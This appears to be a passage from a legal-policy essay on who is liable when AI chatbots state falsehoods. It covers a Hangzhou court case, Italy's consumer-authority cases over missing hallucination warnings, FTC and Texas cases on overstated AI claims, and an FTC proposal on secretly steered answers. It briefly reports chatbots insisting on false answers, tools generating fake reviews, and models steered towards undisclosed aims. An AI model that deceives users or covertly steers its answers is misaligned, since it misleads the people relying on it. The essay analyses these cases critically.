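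The judges also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. A person who sends a chatbot a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat is using the chatbot more like a chart than a book. The developer could reply that it designed the model to produce helpful text and never promised an identification service, but its advertising might contradict this.

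Publishers have less protection for their advertising. The publishers of a guide by the Beardstown Ladies, an Illinois investment club, argued in a New York case on FindLaw that they could not guarantee the facts in the book. The book had overstated the club's returns. But in *Keimer v. Buena Vista Books* (1999), a California case about the same mistake, an appeals court allowed a consumer protection claim over the returns printed on the cover, because the cover was there to sell the book.

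### Is a developer really unable to check?

Developers have won these cases so far, while deployers have lost. The obvious explanation is that a deployer knows the facts about the business its chatbot describes. Aesthetify, for example, could list its doctors' titles on one page. By contrast, according to Song and Wang, the Hangzhou court thought it technically unrealistic for a developer to review every answer to an enormous number of unpredictable questions.

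The distinction is sensible but less clear-cut than the cases suggest. A pharmacy's chatbot may answer questions about thousands of medicines that other companies make, while the 100,000-yuan promise was, on its face, about what the developer itself would do. The court refused to attribute that promise to the company because nobody could sensibly rely on it, not because the subject was outside the company's knowledge.

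A developer can also check some facts automatically. The correct information about Liang's campus was on the college's website, and the chatbot accepted it once he supplied it. The developer already used retrieval, so a court could reasonably ask why the system did not look up the official page when a user disputed a simple fact, or at least stop repeating that its answer was right. The developer might have had a good explanation, such as the cost of extra searches or the difficulty of recognising official sources. The breadth of the chatbot's subject matter does not settle whether the developer took reasonable care.

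Deployers and developers also control different things. The sofa shop can correct its returns policy, but only the developer can retrain the model to admit uncertainty more often, which would benefit the customers of every business that uses the model. It may therefore make sense to hold the deployer responsible for particular facts about its business, and the developer responsible for how the model behaves when it does not know the answer.

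### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers at Oxford, make a broader case for developers' responsibility in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They worry about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may do little harm, but they argue that accumulated errors gradually damage science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies depend on.

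Lawsuits like Liang's are badly suited to this kind of harm, because no single user can prove much of a loss. The three researchers found that EU law imposes only limited duties of truth, on particular sectors. They propose a wider duty, based on those that already apply in science, education, libraries and archives. They also draw on the German autocomplete ruling that Aesthetify cited in its defence. The wider duty would require developers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

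This proposal partly avoids Judge Cason's objection to strict liability, since a developer could comply by reducing errors without eliminating them. Deciding who should judge what is true is harder. A campus either exists or does not, but people disagree in good faith about the causes of a war or the effects of a tax. Governments could also abuse such a duty. China's rules on prohibited AI content, which the Hangzhou court enforces most strictly, cover political material as well as things like violence and pornography. In the United States, a general duty of truth would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

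The Hangzhou judges were more worried about innovation. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, wrote in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that strict liability at this early stage could have a "chilling effect" on the technology. Xiao prefers a fault standard that courts can tighten as they learn what developers can do. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, also thinks it is unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate, but he does not accept the technology's limits as an excuse for doing nothing.

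The worry is reasonable, since a popular chatbot answers so many questions that even a tiny error rate produces many false statements. But even under strict liability, users would have to prove loss and causation, which would eliminate most claims, including Liang's. The innovation argument is also weaker against a duty to reduce errors than against a duty to pay for each one. A regulator could enforce the lighter duty by testing a model on thousands of questions, whereas Liang could show the court only one conversation.

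## Warnings as the remedy: Italy's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

In 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), opened three cases about hallucinations. It accused the companies behind DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI of failing to tell people clearly, in Italian and before they chose the service, that the chatbot might make things up. Unlike Liang's attempt to hold a developer responsible for one false answer, these cases did not depend on any particular answer.

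### A missing warning

The authority relied on Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which correspond to Articles 5 to 7 of the EU directive on unfair practices. It mainly alleged a misleading omission.

Italy's cases began in April 2025 with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes the charge that the only notice in DeepSeek's chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only", was too generic and appeared in English even when the whole conversation was in Italian. The home, registration and log-in pages had no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use stated that answers could contain errors, but they were also in English, behind a link at the bottom of the home page.

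This approach avoids most of the difficulties in the earlier cases. Attribution is simple because the company designs its own screens. The authority has to show that the information was important, that the company did not give it clearly, and that this was likely to affect a consumer's decision. It does not have to ask what anyone knew about a particular answer, or whether the developer could have checked it. DeepSeek could hardly deny the risk of errors, since its own terms acknowledged it.

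The law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* points out that the EU's AI Act would not have required DeepSeek or Nova AI to give this information. The authority used general consumer law to fill the gap.

### Why choosing a free chatbot is a commercial decision

An omission breaks these rules only if it is likely to affect a transactional decision, which Italian law calls a commercial decision. DeepSeek told the authority that its chatbot was free and that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. The authority argued that users still make a commercial decision when they choose DeepSeek over a competitor, and that without a warning they may choose it because they mistakenly believe its answers are fully reliable. In the Nova AI case, the authority added that a commercial decision doesn't require payment, and according to BDK Advokati it cited several Italian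 court rulings in support.

EU case law also interprets "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), which began with another AGCM case, a supermarket had advertised a laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The CJEU held that the term covers decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop. Opening a free chatbot is somewhat like entering a shop, but most chatbot users never buy anything. A better argument may be that users provide their data in exchange for the service. In 2021 Italy's highest administrative court upheld the AGCM's finding that Facebook had misled new users by calling its service free without properly explaining how it used their data commercially.

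The authority also argued that the omission could affect users' later decisions about health, money or legal problems if they believed the chatbot was reliable. People are most likely to suffer real harm from these decisions. But it is unclear how far the directive covers decisions about someone else's product, such as selling shares because of a false answer. The cases ended before the authority had to decide this question.

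### What the companies promised

Italian law allows the authority to close a case without deciding whether a company broke the law if the company offers suitable commitments, which the authority then makes binding. All three cases ended this way, and none of the companies paid a fine.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral | Nova AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | PS12942 | PS12968 | PS12973 |
| Opened | 2 April 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
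| Warning in the chat window when the case opened | "AI-generated, for reference only" (English) | None | None |
| Main promised warning (translated) | "Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers" | "The AI's answers might not be accurate" |
| Commitments accepted | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
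| Time to finish the changes | 90 days | Four months | 60 days |
| Time to report to the authority | 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |

DeepSeek now displays a permanent warning below the box where users type. A similar warning will appear on the registration page, before the button that creates an account (AGCM, 2025). A third will appear inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian in full, which would make Italy the first country with its own version of the site.

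DeepSeek, alone among the three companies, then promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. It would remove poor-quality material from its training data. It would train its models further with specialised questions and answers, and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better outputs. When answering, the models would look up current information and give priority to authoritative sources.

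The authority welcomed this promise as an experiment in "self-correction", but considered the warnings alone sufficient to answer its charge. DeepSeek could therefore have closed the case without making its chatbot more accurate. The promise is also hard to enforce because it contains no target. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, observes that DeepSeek must report that it has taken the measures but need not report that its error rate has fallen. Some of the measures were not new, since DeepSeek had already told the authority that it was improving its training data and using retrieval.

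Mistral, a French developer, contested the case over its chatbot, Le Chat, more strongly. Its help centre carried a warning, but AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025) quotes the authority's complaint that desktop users had to go through four screens to reach it and that it seemed to be available only in English or French. According to AGCM (2026), Mistral replied that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that a pop-up had linked to its terms when people first used the service, and that the chatbot's answers generally told users to check them where necessary. It also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad.

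The authority did not rule on any of these arguments. The claim about common knowledge resembles Aesthetify's defence, which the Hamm court rejected because it thought many consumers trust machines. Mistral had made nearly all of its promised changes before the decision, but translating the rest of its website took longer.

Nova AI is different because its owner, Scaleup of Turkey, offers access to other developers' models through one app. Users could not easily tell which models they would get, or what a paid subscription added. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that Nova AI agreed to explain that it only provides a single interface and does not combine or process the models' answers. It also had to add its own warning about hallucinations, although the models' developers already warned their users. A developer's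 warning may therefore not cover a company that resells access to its chatbot.

### Who should regulate chatbots?

The AGCM had to ask AGCOM, the communications regulator, for an opinion because the practices took place online. AGCOM declined in all three cases. It thought the chatbots worked like search engines, so they came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy.

The AGCM replied that the chatbots search the web only some of the time. To show this, its staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The authority added that, in any case, the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in force.

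The argument affects liability as well as which authority handles the case. The Digital Services Act protects some online intermediaries from liability for content that other people supply. A developer that succeeded in being classed as an intermediary could try to argue that its chatbot's false answers were someone else's content. This would be hard to argue about an answer that the model invented, and the AGCM's analysis makes it harder.

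### Have the companies kept their promises?

A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and the authority can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. The authority can also reopen a case if the facts change or if the company supplied incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information.

The last of the three reporting deadlines would have passed by about the end of July 2026. As of early December, the authority does not appear to have published an assessment of compliance. A published report would be most useful for assessing DeepSeek's work on hallucinations, which outsiders cannot check as easily as the warnings.

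In November 2026 the authority opened another case of this kind, against Use AI, a subscription service that also gives access to several models. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that the authority is concerned about the information on hallucinations, the terms on which free trials turn into monthly subscriptions, and obstacles to cancelling. The case should end within 270 days.

### Do warnings change what people do?

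A good warning would make people reject false answers but not true ones. A permanent banner cannot do this directly, because it is the same whether the answer above it is right or wrong.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer alongside two other ways of discouraging blind trust in AI advice. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school entrance test or estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. The three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly deciding whether to follow the advice.

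The wording of a warning also matters. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with the system less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

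DeepSeek's old notice mostly told users that a computer had written the text, which probably does little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference to how far their views moved, even though nearly all of them believed the label. However, the label described the author as an expert AI model, which may have reassured them.

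Warnings work better when they identify the doubtful statement. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to research and compare products using an AI search tool. Participants relied too much on the tool when it was wrong, but colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information helped them find substantially more of the errors. Similarly, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that fact-checkers' warnings on false news headlines reduced belief in them by 27.6%. But nobody has checked a chatbot's new answer in this way, so a developer would have to rely on the model's own estimate of its confidence, which can be wrong.

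None of these experiments tested the Italian banners on people who used a chatbot for months and had their own money or health at stake. The effect of a warning may well shrink with time. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings, and found a large drop in visual processing by the second viewing. A user who has seen a permanent banner 500 times may no longer notice it, although the AGCM treats its permanence as an advantage.

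DeepSeek's warning inside medical, legal and financial answers looks more promising because it appears only when the stakes are high. Developers cannot leave such warnings to the model, as Mistral suggested. Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested several generations of language models on medical questions and found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

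### When a warning does not cure a false statement

Courts have backed the FTC's view that small print may not correct a misleading message. In *FTC v Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had posted $3.50 cheques to homes and small businesses, with small print saying that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed them. A US appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive because of the overall impression it gave, although the small print was true. The CJEU took a similar approach to food labels in *Teekanne* (2015). A box of fruit tea showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained neither, and the court held that an accurate list of ingredients might not be enough to correct the impression.

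The AGCM's remedy is consistent with this rule in these cases, because the authority complained of missing information and a prominent warning in the user's own language supplies it. A warning would be less effective if the developer had advertised its chatbot as highly accurate, because the warning would contradict the advertisement.

A general warning is also a poor remedy for a specific false statement. Suppose the sofa shop puts DeepSeek's banner under its own chatbot, which then tells a customer she has 60 days to return her sofa. She cannot learn from the banner that the real period is 30 days, or that this particular answer is doubtful. The shop has dealt with the omission under Article 7 of the directive, but it has still given her false information under Article 6. If that information is likely to affect her decision to buy, the banner probably won't protect the shop from liability.

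A company may also use a disclaimer to limit its liability, as the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*. Consumers have more protection than the advertising agents in that case. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a lender failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support, and the chimney later fell through the roof. The surveyor had disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, but the House of Lords held that enforcing the disclaimer against her was unreasonable. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 makes unfair terms in consumer contracts non-binding.

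DeepSeek's terms could raise this issue because, when the case opened, they stated that the consequences of relying on an answer would be "borne by you alone". The authority quoted the sentence but did not challenge it as an unfair term, and DeepSeek committed to translating the terms. If the Italian version keeps the clause, users will more easily learn that it puts the risk on them, but it may not bind them.

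### Who benefits from a warning?

The best argument for warnings is that they are cheap to add and leave people free to decide. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still be useful for drafting a letter or suggesting a recipe, and a user who knows its limits can take more care with a question about medicine. The authority wants consumers to be able to choose "if, when and how" to use these services. It also obtained changes from companies in China, France and Turkey without having to prove a violation, which could have taken years if the companies had appealed.

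Critics doubt that disclosure achieves much. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that lawmakers like it because it looks inexpensive and offends few people, while consumers often ignore or misunderstand what they are told. Chatbot users may also have no practical way to verify an answer, such as one about a drug interaction, and checking every answer takes up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

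Warnings can also help the company more than the user. The Hangzhou court and the judge in *Walters* treated them as evidence that a developer had taken care. If other courts agree, a banner that costs almost nothing could protect a developer from claims by people who never noticed it. That protection would be easier to accept if the law credited warnings only where the developer had shown that they worked or had also taken reasonable steps to reduce the errors.

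The promised warnings also do little to help people compare chatbots, although the authority said that people need information about hallucinations to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors. The three banners are nearly identical, and a chatbot that is wrong once in a thousand answers could carry the same one as a chatbot that is wrong once in ten. Published error rates would be more useful, provided that an independent body chose the test. Otherwise each company would probably pick a test on which its own model did well.

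## False claims about what an AI can do: DoNotPay, Workado, Rytr and Pieces

A company that advertises an error rate for its AI is responsible for that number because its people chose and published it. US regulators have relied on this point more than any other in cases about AI and deception. They usually examine what a company promised about its chatbot, as they would a claim about a car or a vitamin pill, and rarely pursue a company over a chatbot's false answer.

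Nobody then disputes who made the claim, and these cases are mostly about whether it was true and what evidence the company had for it.

### A robot lawyer that no lawyer had tested

DoNotPay sold an online subscription, at one time for $36 every two months, that was supposed to help people with consumer and legal problems. It advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and told subscribers they could sue anyone at the press of a button. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as finding the robot lawyer "astonishingly similar" to human ones. A high-school student had written those words for a section of the newspaper's website that publishes young people's work.

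The complaint describes a subscriber's attempt to sue over an assault. The chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident and gave the same irrelevant reply to anything the subscriber added. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it could not do so.

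DoNotPay employed no lawyers and had not hired any to test the legal features. Its staff had not checked most of the documents for accuracy. The service relied partly on a connection to ChatGPT, and none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive, up-to-date collection of American law.

The FTC brought two counts. The first alleged that DoNotPay claimed its service worked like a human lawyer when this was false or the company had no evidence for it. The second concerned the website check and some advertised features that were not available. The FTC treated bad letters as evidence that the advertising was wrong, not as deceptive statements in their own right, so it never had to decide whether a letter drafted by the AI was DoNotPay's statement or the subscriber's.

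DoNotPay's state of mind might have been worth investigating in a fraud case. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which was investigating the company for practising law without a licence, that the company would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". Its advertising still used the phrase in November 2023. This does not prove that anyone at DoNotPay thought the claim was false, and the FTC did not need to establish whether anyone did.

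The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case. The company may not claim, without competent and reliable evidence, that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional. The order lasts 20 years. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it told Gizmodo that they concerned "a few hundred customers" and services it had long since discontinued.

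The FTC can use the money for refunds, but a refunded subscription does little for someone who lost a good claim because of a bad letter. The FTC might also have struggled to get the money without a settlement. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled out the agency's quickest way of getting compensation for consumers. For a practice that breaks no specific rule, the FTC must now usually win an order first, and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. As in Germany, the company's fault matters more when the aim is to get consumers' money back.

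The commissioners approved the order 5-0. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described the case as holding AI companies to the honesty standards that apply in every industry, not as regulating AI, which Congress had not authorised the FTC to do. He became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, and the agency continued to bring such cases.

### Workado's 98.3% accuracy

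DoNotPay had no tests to support its main claim. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, had test results, but for a different kind of text.

In *Pfizer* (1972), a case about a sunburn treatment, the FTC developed the rule that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The agency restated the rule in a 1984 policy statement. The reasoning is that consumers assume a company has grounds for what it tells them, so a claim made without grounds can be deceptive even if later tests prove it true. The evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider enough. A company must also have at least the level of proof its advertisement implies, and advertising a figure like 98.3% implies that it was measured.

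Workado's AI Content Detector was supposed to identify whether a person or an AI had written a text. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway, not Workado, built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They trained it to detect machine-written academic text, using summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text.

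Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado had done no tests of its own. Its evidence therefore covered only research summaries by ChatGPT, although its advertised claim was about blog posts by four AI systems.

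The FTC's press release gives the accuracy of Workado's detector on general text as 53%. In the complaint, however, that figure is the share of AI-written texts that the detector identified as AI-written. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that it classified correctly.

An AI detector's accuracy depends partly on the mix of texts it is tested on. Suppose a test contains 1,000 AI-written texts and 1,000 human ones. The model catches 532 of the AI texts and correctly clears 958 of the human ones, so it is right 1,490 times out of 2,000, or 74.5%. If only 200 of the 2,000 texts were by AI, the same model would be right about 1,831 times, or nearly 92%, though it would be no better at detecting either kind of text. It would flag about 182 texts as AI-written, of which people would have written about 76. A student accused of cheating would want to know how many of the flagged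 texts were written by people, which the accuracy figures don't show.

The FTC called Workado's detector barely better than a coin toss. That comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught, but it is too harsh for the product as a whole, because the detector wrongly flags human writing less often than the half of the time a coin toss would.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, Workado must have suitable evidence each time it makes a claim about how well its detectors work. Old tests may not be enough, because a detector's accuracy on text from a 2023 chatbot may be a poor guide to its accuracy on text from this year's chatbots. The company must keep its test data and records of why the data suit the product's expected uses and how it kept training material out of the tests. It also had to email its subscribers but did not have to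 pay anything.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The second group also wanted the company to publish how well the detector worked. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

Workado can therefore keep selling the same detector as long as it doesn't exaggerate how well it works. The substantiation rule prevents false numbers but doesn't require companies to publish their error rates. A company may publish none to be safe, which leaves buyers with nothing to compare. The rule also covers implied claims, such as DoNotPay's phrase "robot lawyer", so a company cannot avoid it just by leaving out the percentage.

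### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment for their medical records. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patients' data in real time. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a marketing line in which the company promised that the product would draft notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

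Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. These are the same number, so a hospital reading the advertisement could not tell whether they were two measurements or one measurement with two names.

Either rate means little until the company explains what it counted. The first thing to settle is the denominator, the total number of things among which the errors occurred. By the time of the settlement in September 2024, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Suppose that an average summary has 20 sentences and 300 words (these lengths are invented). One error in 100,000 could then mean any of the following:

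| Rate measured per | Number in 5.4 million summaries | Severe hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 5.4 million | 54 |
| Sentence | 108 million | 1,080 |
| Word | 1.62 billion | 16,200 |

The definition of "severe" matters just as much. It could cover any invented fact that might change a patient's treatment, or only those that a doctor failed to correct before signing the note. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, but it might not count because nothing in it is invented.

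The rate also depends on which summaries the company tested. Notes on routine knee operations are probably easier to summarise than notes on a patient with six illnesses who has moved between three wards.

Such a low rate is also hard to prove. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's full-time work. A company could use another AI system to do the checking, but any severe errors it missed would make the measured rate lower than the true rate.

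The attorney general's office concluded that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Because the case settled, no court tested the metrics. The state's case was stronger because of how hospitals use the software. According to the agreement, quoted in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the products "are meant to be relied on by physicians and other medical staff". A doctor who believes that severe errors almost never happen has less reason to check a summary against the original notes.

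Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. It signed a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise that the state files in court. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly explain what the metric means or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about the risks of its products, including misuses that could harm people.

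Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The rate may be accurate if Pieces measured it carefully under a narrow definition of hallucination. But it could still have misled hospitals that didn't know the definition and assumed a broader one.

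The Texas remedy suits this problem better than a simple ban on false claims, because a hospital that knows the number's definition and denominator can judge it for itself. The remedy also gives Pieces the option of an outside audit, an independent check that the FTC declined to require from Workado. Neither the disclosures nor an audit would directly help patients, who never saw the advertisement. A patient harmed by an invented diagnosis would have to sue the hospital or Pieces over the treatment.

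### Rytr and the supply of false reviews

In its case against Rytr, the FTC went beyond advertising and came close to making a company liable for its AI's false output. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 uses, such as writing emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, these included writing customer reviews.

In one example from the FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The software produced a review by a dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less hair and had a shinier coat. The user had mentioned none of this, so the review would almost certainly be false if the user posted it. These invented details, which people would call hallucinations in other settings, made the review convincing.

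Twenty-four subscribers each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a month, and another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC's first count alleged that Rytr gave its subscribers, who got what they had asked for, the means to deceive shoppers with false reviews. Supplying others with the means of deceiving consumers is unlawful under a theory called means and instrumentalities. The theory comes from *FTC v Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the truth, but their customers did not, and the Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible. The FTC's second count alleged that offering unlimited false reviews was an unfair practice. Neither count accused Rytr of deceiving its own subscribers.

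Rytr settled with the FTC, whose commissioners voted three to two in December 2024 to approve a *Decision and Order* banning the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Rytr did not have to pay any money. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the case, arguing that AI-generated fake reviews make markets less efficient and that the success of dishonest practices depends largely on how well the law is enforced.

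### The two dissents

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson argued that the majority had stretched the old theory too far. In most earlier cases, he wrote, the defendant had supplied something inherently deceptive or with no honest use, or had written misleading marketing material for others to repeat. Rytr's tool could also help a customer write an honest review. If it were illegal to supply a tool merely because it could be used dishonestly, the makers of pencils and word processors would be breaking the law too. He also thought that punishing a company for a writing tool raised free speech concerns.

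Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. His example was *Waltham Watch v FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to another business and did nothing, though it knew the business was using the name to mislead buyers.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) concentrated on the unfairness count. Holyoak objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted any of the reviews, so any injury was speculative. She also argued that the majority had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who read the shampoo review might remember that her own dog had been shedding more, and add this to an honest review. Holyoak also doubted that the drafts were Rytr's misrepresentations, because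 users chose the tone and decided whether to edit the text and whether to post it.

The missing reviews were a serious gap in the FTC's case. But the dissenters' example of a customer polishing a first draft doesn't fit the heaviest users, because nobody has honest experience of enough removal firms to write 83,000 reviews of them. Rytr's records arguably gave it reason to know what these subscribers were doing, which is the standard Ferguson proposed. The FTC could have filed a narrower complaint focused on those accounts and on reviews that investigators had found online. It could then have asked for a limit on the number of reviews per subscriber, which would have let honest users keep using the tool for drafting.

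### The FTC changes its mind

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the Trump administration had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr agreed to have the order set aside.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the two dissents. It recognises at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable for providing the means of deception:

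- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break Section 5.

The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr met none of these conditions. Rytr had not created deceptive marketing material itself, and its tool had legitimate uses. The huge number of reviews subscribers generated did not satisfy the third condition, because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using the reviews to deceive people. The unfairness count failed because the complaint showed neither a likely injury nor any serious attempt to weigh the tool's benefits.

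The decision makes it harder to hold the supplier of an AI tool liable under Section 5 for what its customers do with the output. It also reintroduces a knowledge requirement into a law that does not usually have one, although "reason to know" is easier to prove than the scienter needed for fraud. The law firm Fox Rothschild says in *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* that the FTC is turning its attention from tools that can write fake reviews to the businesses that publish them. The agency had also sent companies a letter about its 2024 rule against fake reviews.

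The effect on chatbots that talk to consumers is smaller. Rytr's subscribers could read and correct a review before anyone else saw it, which is why Holyoak treated the text as theirs. Nobody reads the sofa shop chatbot's answer before the buyer does, so the shop could hardly argue that the 60-day answer was a draft or that the buyer was responsible for it.

The Rytr decision would be more helpful to the developer of the shop's underlying model. The developer could argue that it supplied a general tool with many honest uses and had no reason to know that the shop's chatbot would mislead anyone. The FTC might reply that the developer's model generated the false sentence, so the developer's role was closer to supplying deceptive marketing material. The decision weakens that reply because the FTC did not treat text generated by Rytr's software as material that Rytr had created. The decision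 does not address a developer that runs its own public chatbot, with no business between it and the consumer.

No court reviewed either the original order or its reversal. A future Commission could return to the view behind the original order, and state attorneys general can apply their own laws differently.

The reversal did not change the rules on advertising. The FTC cited DoNotPay with approval and promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. States have since made similar arguments about claims that ChatGPT is safe. In 2026 the FTC also published proposed settlements with MindSift and CMG Media, listed in PolicyRisk's *AI Content Firm Settles FTC Claims*. The news site 404 Media had reported in 2023 that both companies told advertisers they could target people using conversations picked up by phones and other devices. A case over such a sales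 pitch would need no new legal theory, because people at the companies made the pitch. The FTC's 2026 proposal on deliberately steered answers goes further, since it covers an AI system's answers to its users.

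## Deliberate changes to a model's answers: the FTC's 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their models' answers towards an aim they have not told users about. The sofa chatbot that recommends manufacturers in return for secret payments would be an example, although the FTC's own examples are mostly political. In cases like DoNotPay the agency had examined only what companies claimed about their products, so the proposal brings it closer to examining the answers themselves. The policy would treat secret steering as deceptive but would generally leave accidental hallucinations alone. A company's intentions therefore seem to matter under the proposal, although they are not usually relevant under the law it applies.

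### An order from the president

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. The order directed the FTC to explain how its ban on deception affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, warned in March that the agency had little case law to rely on, because none of its AI cases appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits. By contrast, the FTC could base its 1983 test for deception on decades of rulings.

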